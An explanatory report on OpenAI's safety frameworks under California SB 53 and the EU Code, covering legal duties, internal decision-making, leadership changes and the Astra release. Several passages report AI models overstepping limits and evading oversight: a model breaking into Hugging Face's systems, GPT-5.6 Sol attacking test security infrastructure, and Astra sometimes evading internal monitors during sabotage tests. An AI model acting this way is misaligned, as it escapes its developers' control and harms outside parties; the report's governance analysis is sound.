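# Who answers for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework under California SB 53 and the EU Code

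## What do SB 53 and the EU Code require, and which OpenAI document is meant to meet them?

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing its AI models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023, when no law required one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) now requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) make much the same commitment, and can use the Code to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act.

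OpenAI now names the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, as its document for both regimes. It is the company's official framework under SB 53, but only the public summary of a safety and security framework under the EU Code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the separate Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and described the new document as applying the relevant parts of that approach to specific legal obligations. Understanding how OpenAI handles dangerous models therefore requires reading both, but the Frontier Governance Framework is the place to start for what California can enforce.

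### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The State of California's enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has the heaviest duties.

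The law is aimed at "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to fit one of these patterns:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
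- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Manipulating public opinion is not on the list.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must address ten subjects. The developer must explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it applies, and how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover internal governance, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to safety incidents, and the adoption of national and international standards. Finally, the developer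 must explain when it will update the framework and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

SB 53 sets no capability threshold and prescribes no safeguards. The developer writes its own rules, and the state can then hold it to them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes this as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims. It lists the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices California still has to make. That choice matters a lot because a vaguely worded framework is hard to breach.

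The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card, the technical document that developers usually publish alongside a model, can serve as this report.

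Under SB 53, a developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public does not see these summaries. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules in the same round of amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

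A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if someone is hurt or killed as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition is narrow, so a model that breaks into another company's systems without injuring anyone may not meet it.

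SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their own framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog group that finds a breach can only complain. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents may report violations to the Attorney General,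 and the law forbids retaliation against them. Even the maximum penalty is small for these companies. It equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and OpenAI's revenue is far higher.

California has kept adding to these rules. In August 2026 OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026). The following month Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026), they set criteria for independent AI verification organisations and create a state register of AI auditors, due by January 2029. Newsom then ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California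 agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). SB 53 as enacted in 2025 doesn't require an independent audit, only that a developer describe how it uses third parties.

### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission published the EU Code in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and it sets no revenue test. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires every such provider to evaluate its models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A provider that does not sign must show by other means that it meets these requirements.

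OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign the EU Code. A year later, in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), it presented the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework together as the internal governance behind its support for the Code.

By signing, OpenAI took on the chapter's ten commitments. The central one is to write, apply and update a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, and to give access to it to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. Unlike SB 53, the Code names risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For each, the signatory must decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

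The EU Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk across the organisation, from board-level oversight down to the people who own and monitor particular risks, and to give them the resources to do the work. SB 53 requires "internal governance practices" but doesn't specify them further.

Signatories must also give the AI Office a model report for each covered model, with the risk assessment and the reasons for judging the risk acceptable. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that those reasons no longer hold, for example after further training or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it will consider an update every six months. It will skip that update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts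 as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

The public gets less under the Code, which asks signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. This is why the Frontier Governance Framework is the framework itself under SB 53 but a summary of one under the Code.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model, and can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company of OpenAI's size, that maximum is many times California's. The fines are for breaching the Act, so breaking a commitment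 in the Code is not itself an offence, but a signatory that does so loses its easiest way of showing that it complies with the Act.

### The documents from 2023 to 2026

The first Preparedness Framework, a beta version dated 18 December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion, and model autonomy (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI would score a model in each category on a four-level scale from low to critical, before and after applying mitigations. It would release a model only if the score after mitigation was medium or below, and would not develop the model further if that score was critical.

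The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, replaced the four levels with two thresholds. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and the safeguards must also be in place during development. The new version cut the tracked categories to three: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It moved nuclear and radiological risks, along with several forms of autonomy and deception, to a list of "research categories" for further study.

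OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would instead handle it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

Some definitions also changed. In 2023 a model reached the critical level in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. The 2025 wording is "in many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier to meet. The 2025 text specified no safeguards for models at that level and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified some. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, called the new version clearly better than the old, mainly because it covers misaligned models inside the company. The post also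 criticized the sections on safeguards for giving no level of assurance, which it said left the document without much of a commitment.

It is unclear which document served as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 between 1 January, when the law began to require one, and 28 May 2026. Neither OpenAI's May announcement nor the Frontier Governance Framework mentions a predecessor. The Preparedness Framework is the obvious candidate, since OpenAI had already published it and it covered thresholds, safeguards, security and governance. But OpenAI wrote the published version five months before SB 53 became law and used a different definition of harm. The uncertainty matters for the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, because departing from the Preparedness Framework would have broken SB 53's duty to follow one's framework only if it was OpenAI's framework under that law.

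On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the Preparedness Framework again, to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The post gave no publication date for the revised version. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

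OpenAI appears not to have published a rewritten framework by early December 2026. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its first model at that level, and linked to the April 2025 framework as the standard it had applied. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". An 18 November post, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, again described safeguards from training through to release. For now, OpenAI describes its newest practices in blog posts that supplement the April 2025 text. Those posts are not the SB 53 framework, but the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to them.

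### How the two current documents differ

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Role | OpenAI's own policy, which may go beyond the law | SB 53 framework; public summary for the EU Code |
| Risks | Three tracked categories: biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Four areas: cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
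| Scale of harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Levels | High and Critical thresholds | Tiers 1 to 3, except for manipulation |
| Effect of reaching a level | Set safeguards at High; a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | None tied to a tier; OpenAI judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
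| Manipulation | Outside the framework since 2025 | Included, with no defined tier |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Safeguards for large-scale internal use at High in cybersecurity; safeguards during development at Critical | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models circumventing oversight |

The tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons mostly restate the Preparedness Framework's thresholds. Tier 3 for cyber offence repeats the framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, and Tier 2 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks repeats its definition of High. The tiers for loss of control are newer. OpenAI bases them on abilities such as evading monitoring and working unsupervised for long periods, most of which the framework keeps in its research categories. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

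The bigger difference is what happens when a model reaches a level. Only the Preparedness Framework promises to halt development at Critical. The Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI decides what is acceptable by reviewing the risk tiers and its safeguards and allowing a margin for safety, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group. Whether a model has reached a threshold is also partly a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. It is much harder to catch a company breaking a promise that depends on its own judgment. The Attorney General might argue that the two documents form one framework, since OpenAI writes that together they describe its practices. SB 53 also defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk. OpenAI could answer that it named one document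 to meet the law and kept the other for practices that go beyond it.

Manipulation returned because the EU Code requires signatories to assess it. In the chapter on risk tiers, OpenAI briefly states that its approach to manipulation "remains exploratory" and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This argument has some merit, because an influence campaign shows up in the behaviour of many accounts over time, and a test of a single model could easily miss it. But without a tier, there is nothing to measure a model against before release, which is when the Code calls for a decision. OpenAI's 2023 framework did have a scale for persuasion, which ran from the effect of a low-quality article up to the power to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

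OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use more narrowly than the wording of SB 53 suggests it should. The law requires a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI applies its process to internally deployed models only in some cases, and only for that risk. An unreleased model that helped an employee design a weapon would be a catastrophic risk from internal use under the statute, but the process OpenAI describes for internal models would not cover it.

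## Who decides inside OpenAI, and which company is legally responsible?

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's CEO, or someone the CEO designates, decides whether to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group advises on the decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it. OpenAI OpCo LLC is legally responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU Code. OpenAI's two frameworks assign these roles to posts, groups and companies, not to named individuals.

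### The Safety Advisory Group

The group consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Its review of a model starts with a Capabilities Report, which contains the results of the automated tests that OpenAI runs on every covered model before deployment. The group uses this report to determine whether the model has crossed the High or Critical threshold. If the evidence is insufficient, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. It also has the final say on whether the framework covers a model.

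If a model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews a Safeguards Report, which describes how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards block each route, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. Under the framework, the group will try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. It also considers what other companies have released, because a dangerous model already on the market raises the baseline level of risk against which the group judges OpenAI's model.

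OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates, appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate. The framework does not give the group's size or name its members. In April 2025 a company spokesperson said Sandhini Agarwal was leading the group, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a full list of members.

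If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, OpenAI can ask the group to process a report urgently, and the chair should coordinate with leadership on an immediate response. The framework sets no deadline for this.

### Can anyone stop the CEO?

This arrangement is open to criticism because the Safety Advisory Group can't block anything. The CEO can reject its advice and accept whatever risk remains. The CEO can also decide without hearing from the group, which OpenAI says in Appendix B "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". And since the CEO or a delegate picks the members every year, someone who objects too often may not be picked again.

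There is a reasonable case for giving one person the final say. A committee that could delay a release just by failing to reach a view would also be a poor safeguard, and it would blur who was accountable. Under the framework, OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Employees can also report suspected violations of the framework, but overruling the group is not a violation, and OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the public when it happens.

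That leaves the board as the main check. When OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee in May of that year, the directors leading it included Sam Altman, the CEO whose decisions it would examine. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee without him. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman.

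The committee's power to act alone is less clear. Appendix B lets it review leadership's decisions and demand reports, but gives the board the power to reverse a decision or order a different course. The September 2024 announcement similarly gave the committee authority to delay a release "along with the full board". Fortune (2025), however, described Kolter's four-person panel as able to halt a release if it finds a system unsafe. The article appeared in November 2025, just after a restructuring in which OpenAI made governance commitments in connection with reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those commitments may have given the committee more power than it had under Appendix B, which dates from April 2025.

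The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and model evaluations. He is the committee's second member with deep technical knowledge of AI, so the committee should be less likely to accept a reassuring briefing without question.

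The committee can ask for the documents, but it still depends heavily on those briefings to know when to ask. Appendix B doesn't require leadership to get the committee's consent before a release, or to notify it each time the CEO rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

### The two companies that answer to regulators

The Frontier Governance Framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 for covered models in the United States. If California's Attorney General sued over a breach, that company would most likely be the defendant. SB 53's penalties apply to the developer, so the person who approved a release would not have to pay them.

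In Europe, OpenAI Ireland Limited is the "provider" of OpenAI's models with systemic risk, and the AI Act places its duties on the provider. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes", but OpenAI doesn't explain what this oversight involves. Appendix B of the framework expressly gives the main board the power to reverse a decision, but the framework gives the Irish directors no such express power. As directors of the provider, they could presumably refuse to offer a model in the EU, though it is unclear whether they would refuse one that OpenAI's CEO had already approved.

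The Frontier Governance Framework barely describes how OpenAI decides to release a model, and it refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for "additional detail". This reference is the main link between the legal responsibilities and the people making decisions, and it gives a regulator little to enforce. Even if Appendix B counts as part of the SB 53 framework, it allows the CEO to release a model without consulting the Safety Advisory Group.

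The public summary doesn't show who inside OpenAI is responsible for each risk, although the EU Code requires the company to assign those responsibilities. The fuller version that the AI Office can see may show this.

### Who can change the Frontier Governance Framework

Those who may propose changes are the Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership, the Head of Safety Systems, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel and the Head of Preparedness. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained.

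OpenAI's legal department runs the process and decides which updates the framework needs to stay adequate and "state-of-the-art". This makes sense for a legal compliance document, but it also means that lawyers, rather than the people who test models, have the most influence over its commitments.

Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited "for oversight". OpenAI must then publish the changes and its reasons for them in a changelog within 30 days of the update, the same deadline as in SB 53. OpenAI titled this part of the document "Update and approval process" but doesn't identify who approves an update. The managers of OpenAI OpCo LLC, the company responsible under SB 53, have no stated role either. Under the Preparedness Framework, however, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the CEO or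 a delegate decides.

OpenAI has also committed to assess the Frontier Governance Framework at least once every 12 months, counting from the dates SB 53 and the EU Code took effect. For California, the first assessment is due by 1 January 2027. OpenAI must consider whether the framework is still adequate, and its legal department decides which factors matter, such as new laws, more capable models or incidents elsewhere in the industry. OpenAI promises to draw up and carry out a plan to fix the problem if it finds that it has not adhered to the EU Code, but it makes no equivalent promise for SB 53.

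### The Astra decision

Astra was the first model to trigger the Preparedness Framework's rule for Critical capability, which requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the 2025 text, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI based this conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. It didn't say whether it had used the fast track, which seems designed for cases like this. The company restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, protected its weights more strongly, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including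 in training. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

OpenAI had already paused some training because of the Hugging Face incident. It stopped certain reinforcement learning runs for two weeks, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and held back its largest planned run for longer. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI also described a rule that lets staff well below the CEO stop work. When monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

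This was a partial halt, since smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. Whether it was enough depends partly on when the duty to halt began. On 7 August OpenAI had found only that Astra might be Critical. But OpenAI wrote in the Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. On that approach, the duty began on 7 August and lasted until OpenAI had specified its Critical safeguards.

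OpenAI could argue that the controls it announced that day were the specification. The closest thing to a published standard came on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. It says that safeguards for a model at this level must stop malicious users from developing exploits for hardened critical systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes by itself. OpenAI had restarted the largest run four days earlier. It said it did so only after putting new safety and security requirements in place, so it may have settled the standard internally before publishing it.

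The evidence that Astra had reached Critical was strong. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face incident to look for that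 behaviour. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and initially limited its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could still sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Under Appendix B, the CEO or a delegate decides whether to accept a remaining risk like this, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group.

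OpenAI's four posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September don't identify who made that decision. They use "we" throughout and don't mention the Safety Advisory Group, the CEO or the Safety and Security Committee. Press reports name only the people who spoke for the company. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quoted Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, describing Astra's capabilities to reporters on 1 September. Politis' *OpenAI's New Astra Model Triggers Tougher Safety Measures*, relaying Reuters, said she oversaw the company's safety work. Axios reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had spoken at the briefing on 18 August. Either of them may have taken part in the decision, but neither report says they made it. If OpenAI followed Appendix B, the CEO or a delegate approved the release, and the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the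 evidence unless leadership chose to go ahead without the group.

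## Who has led preparedness at OpenAI since 2023?

Three people have held the title of Head of Preparedness at OpenAI, none for a full year. The post was empty for most of 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have named a successor to Dylan Scandinaro, the third head, who left the post in the summer of 2026.

| Period | Who led the work | How the public learned of the next change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | A press report |
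| July 2024 to March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, with Tejal Patwardhan managing daily work | His LinkedIn post, three weeks later |
| March 2025 to February 2026 | No head; several teams shared the work | Sam Altman advertised the job on X |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | A press report, which OpenAI partly denied |
| Since the end of July 2026 | No named head; leads for three risk areas report to Saachi Jain | No further change known by early December |

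### Madry and Quiñonero Candela

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team to assess whether its models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways to contain them. Madry, a professor at MIT, was the team's first head. In May 2024 OpenAI also put him on its Safety and Security Committee, which then included staff as well as directors.

Two months later the company moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing it. The news site The Information reported the move, which came days before US senators wrote to Altman about safety at OpenAI, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. Rogelberg (2025) wrote in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* that AI safety remained a related part of Madry's new job. But one former senior employee, speaking anonymously, told Obsolete that Madry had been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered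 at all".

Quiñonero Candela took over in July 2024, and Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, ran the team from day to day. An OpenAI spokesperson later said Quiñonero Candela was "really closely involved" in preparing the second version of the Preparedness Framework, but he had left the post by the time it came out. In mid-April 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI, because he wanted to write code again after years in management. OpenAI published the framework the next day, while the team created to carry it out had no head.

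### The 2025 reorganisation

OpenAI didn't replace him. The spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared preparedness work, with different teams focused on capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. The company had also consolidated "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group.

Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group and by mid-April had done so for two months. The spokesperson described her as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including the decisions about which mitigations a model needed. She was therefore the closest OpenAI had to a single person in charge of preparedness for most of 2025, although her group was advisory and the people running the tests worked outside it.

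OpenAI said it rotated the group's leadership to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Agarwal's one-year term should have ended around February 2026, and it is unclear whether she stayed on after that. She left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), so she was not the chair when Astra came up for review in August. The company does not appear to have named a later chair.

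### The search and Scandinaro's appointment

On 27 December 2025, five days before SB 53 took effect, Altman announced on X that OpenAI was hiring a Head of Preparedness and warned applicants that it would be "a stressful job". The position offered $555,000 a year plus equity.

Altman described three main problems for the new head: how to give cybersecurity defenders the most advanced capabilities while keeping attackers from using them, how to release biological capabilities safely, and how to become confident that systems able to improve themselves are safe to run. These match the three tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework. He also mentioned harm to users' mental health, which the framework doesn't track.

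The new law may have influenced the timing, but nothing public shows that it did. OpenAI had a more immediate reason, since it had warned earlier that month that some upcoming models could present a "high" cybersecurity risk. Rogelberg named Madry as the previous head and didn't mention Quiñonero Candela, whose time in the job had evidently attracted little notice.

OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. Altman said Scandinaro would "prepare for and mitigate" severe risks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same month, so he probably arrived after much of the safety work on that model was done. He held the post in May, when OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework.

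### Heidecke's departure

The Head of Preparedness was never OpenAI's most senior safety post. Johannes Heidecke, who joined the company in 2021, became head of safety systems in 2024, after Lilian Weng left. His work included the preparedness evaluations and model alignment, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

Wired reported on 10 July 2026 that Heidecke had told staff he was leaving (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*). In a memo that Wired saw, chief research officer Mark Chen said the safety teams would now report to Amelia (Mia) Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

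Chen wrote in the memo that OpenAI was reorganising because it was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Putting one executive in charge of both research and safety should make it easier to settle disputes between them quickly. But because that executive is also responsible for research progress, they may be tempted to settle those disputes in favour of speed. Stan noted that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

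Fortune (2026) reported that Heidecke left a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. None of these reports shows that the incident caused his departure. Scandinaro was still in his post at that point, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026).

### Did OpenAI disband the team?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the newspaper, the company had given responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams, as part of a "streamlining process" before its planned stock market listing.

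On 18 August, OpenAI denied disbanding its Preparedness team. In a statement to Engadget and other outlets, a spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety" (Engadget, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026).

Much of the Financial Times' account is undisputed. OpenAI divides the work by type of risk, and Scandinaro no longer leads it. He stayed at the company and moved to research on the implications of self-improving AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that nobody appears to have lost a job.

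Accounts differ on whether a team still exists and how much changed in July. Engadget understood that Scandinaro's departure from the post was the only change, and apologised for its original story. The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to its article but kept the original text, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Both accounts could be partly right. OpenAI had already spread preparedness work across several teams in 2025. If Scandinaro never reunited all of it, the same specialists would have kept doing the same jobs after his move, and OpenAI could fairly say that it hadn't disbanded anything. But losing the only person in charge of all the work could still look like the end of the team to an outsider, or even to some staff.

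Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended a restructuring that would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". This casts some doubt on the claim that only one job changed, but he may have been talking about the wider reorganisation that Chen had announced in July.

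On the public evidence, "disbanded" is probably too strong a word for what happened to this team, but OpenAI's denial did not mention that the team had lost its leader. The report was easy to believe because OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than humans, in May 2024, and its AGI readiness team that October. The Mission Alignment team followed in February 2026, according to Gizmodo. Those earlier cases are only weak evidence of what happened to this team.

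OpenAI does not appear to have said who works mainly on preparedness and who manages them, which would settle most of this. Nor does it appear to have named a successor to Scandinaro. Jain's position is also a little unclear. In July she was the interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent one, but in August the company called her "our head of safety".

### One owner or several?

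The Frontier Governance Framework still lists the Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it. Leaving the post empty is unlikely to breach SB 53, because the framework doesn't require the holder to propose any. It also makes little practical difference to OpenAI. The Head of Safety Systems and the Safety Advisory Group are on the same list, so Jain can propose any change that Scandinaro could have.

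The vacancy matters more when something goes wrong and a regulator asks who was in charge. OpenAI would presumably name Jain, which would be reasonable. But her job covers much more than catastrophic risk, and responsibility below her is split three ways.

The split also doesn't match the risks that OpenAI must assess under the EU Code. The three areas in its August statement leave out harmful manipulation, nuclear and radiological threats, and the parts of loss of control that go beyond self-improvement. OpenAI may well have people responsible for these, but it hasn't publicly named them. A Head of Preparedness would be the natural person to notice if no one was responsible for a risk.

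There is a good case for spreading the work out. Judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes very different expertise from judging whether it can break into a hardened server. The Next Web argued that a central team's warnings can be filed and then ignored because the people writing the assessments are not the people closest to the models. Specialists who work alongside the engineers can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. Chen similarly said in July that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

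The record since July gives this view some support. The restrictions on Astra came about a week after the reported change. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, around the start of October, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI could evidently still stop a launch without a Head of Preparedness. But in both cases, OpenAI's own tests had clearly flagged the model. A harder case would be a model with ambiguous results and a launch date a few days away.

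That is where a single owner would help most. Specialists on product teams have colleagues who want to ship the product, and each specialist sees only part of the danger. For instance, a model that breaks out of a test environment is both a cybersecurity problem and a loss-of-control problem, and two leads could each judge their own part tolerable. One person responsible for all the risks can consider them together and hold every area to the same standard of evidence, and is easier to question afterwards. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. The employee may have been describing a time when the team had a head, so appointing one might not be enough to fix this.

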